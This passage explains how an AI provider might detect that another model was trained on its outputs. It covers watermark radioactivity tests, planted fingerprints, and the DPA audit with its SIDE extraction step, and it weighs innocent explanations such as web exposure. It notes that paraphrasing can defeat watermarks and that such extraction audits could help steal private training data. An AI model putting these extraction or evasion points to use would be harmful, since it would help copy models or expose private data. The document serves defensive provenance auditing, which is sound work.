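In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the same green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and the student uses green tokens 51% of the time, z would be about 0.6 in 1,000 tokens of its output, which is consistent with chance. In 100,000 tokens it would be about 6.3, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in a billion tests. The test has to count repeated phrases only once, because the same words give the same green tokens every time and would inflate the score.

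Sander and colleagues could detect that a student had trained on watermarked text, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The p-value is the chance that a model that had never trained on watermarked text would score at least as high. A provider that tested 1,000 of these innocent models at this threshold would expect 0.01 false accusations. The result applies to suspects whose parameters are public, which makes the test more sensitive. In an extraction loop, every answer could carry the watermark, so the signal should be strong at first.

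The provider must watermark its answers before the copier collects them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about datasets in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, and add that watermarks can make the data less useful and may not survive paraphrasing.

### Fingerprints and an audit that resembles the loop

A fingerprint is a more specific habit that a student could have learned from the teacher. The provider can plant one, for example by using the same invented company in every answer about frustration of contract. If the provider plants 20 such details and an unrelated model has an independent 1% chance of producing each, that model has about a 1.4 in a million chance of producing five or more. The provider needs a record of the planted details and enough access to test the suspected model for them.

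Other fingerprints occur naturally. A student may share its teacher's mistakes, but this evidence can be weak. One student model in Oliynyk and colleagues' work repeated only about a fifth of its teacher's mistakes. A provider would also need to know how often unrelated models make the same mistakes.

Huang and colleagues developed a broader test called Distribution Provenance Audit (DPA). It is for dataset owners who suspect that someone has trained a model on their data but who can only query that model. In the paper's example, an online clinic suspects a company of using the clinic's conversations between patients and doctors. The company insists that it used only conversations generated by ChatGPT.

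Membership inference, a standard approach, scores a text to estimate whether a model trained on it. Lower scores should indicate training data, but the method failed in this example. For a model trained on paraphrased conversations, the clinic's originals scored 0.411, while ChatGPT's text, which the model had not seen, scored 0.115. Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT's text scored lower because it was more predictable.

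DPA therefore compares whole collections of text. Its extraction step, SIDE (Self-Instruct Data Extraction), starts with text that the suspect model is likely to produce and uses it to draw out more, so that the auditor's own prompts don't bias the sample. A second step measures how closely this sample resembles the owner's data in meaning and wording. The auditor then uses a statistical test to judge whether the resemblance is too strong for a model that never used the data. SIDE is much like the extraction loop, but the auditor runs it instead of the copier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an audit this good at recovering a training distribution could also help someone steal private data.

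They define the auditor's advantage as

| P(accuse | model used the data) − P(accuse | model did not) |.

An audit that flags 95% of the models trained on the data in question and 5% of the others has an advantage of 0.90, and one that flags every model has an advantage of zero. Huang and colleagues report that DPA did consistently better than earlier audits on medical and legal models, including when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed it through another model. In that last case, the company trained a teacher on the clinic's conversations and then distilled it into the released model using ChatGPT's text. Words typical of the clinic's data, such as "ChatDoctor" and "query", were still prominent in the released model's output.

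A provider could adapt this test by using its own answers as the reference data. That would probably be harder than in the clinic's case, because the clinic's conversations differed clearly from ChatGPT's, while many recent models write similarly.

### Innocent explanations

Even a perfect match would show only that the teacher's text reached the student somehow. A lot of that text is on the public web, including the *Alpaca* examples and many ChatGPT conversations that users have posted. A model trained on a recent copy of the web may therefore pick up a teacher's habits even if its developer never sent the teacher a prompt. A tiny p-value in a watermark test rules out coincidence but not this indirect exposure.

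How strongly a trace points to extraction depends on how common it is among models that weren't extracted. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test flags 95% of extracted students but also 30% of models trained only on web text, and that 10% of the models under suspicion were extracted. A positive result then raises the probability of extraction from 10% to 26%. This is why a provider needs to run the test on comparable models whose training it knows about.

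Traces can also arrive through another model. The clinic example shows that they can survive a further round of distillation, so a small company that builds on an openly available model could inherit traces of Claude if that model's developer trained it on Claude's answers. Shared sources can also explain why two models give similar answers, particularly when they make the same mistakes. Two models that give the same wrong answer about postal acceptance may have been trained on the same bad textbook.

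A provider could use a separate key to watermark its answers to a group of suspicious accounts. Text from other customers would not carry that mark, so finding it in a student would connect the student to those accounts, although someone could have published or resold the answers. The provider could also check whether the student resembles the teacher most closely on the subjects those accounts asked about. Neither test would show whether the student wrote the prompts, because the answers leave the same kind of trace whoever asked the question.
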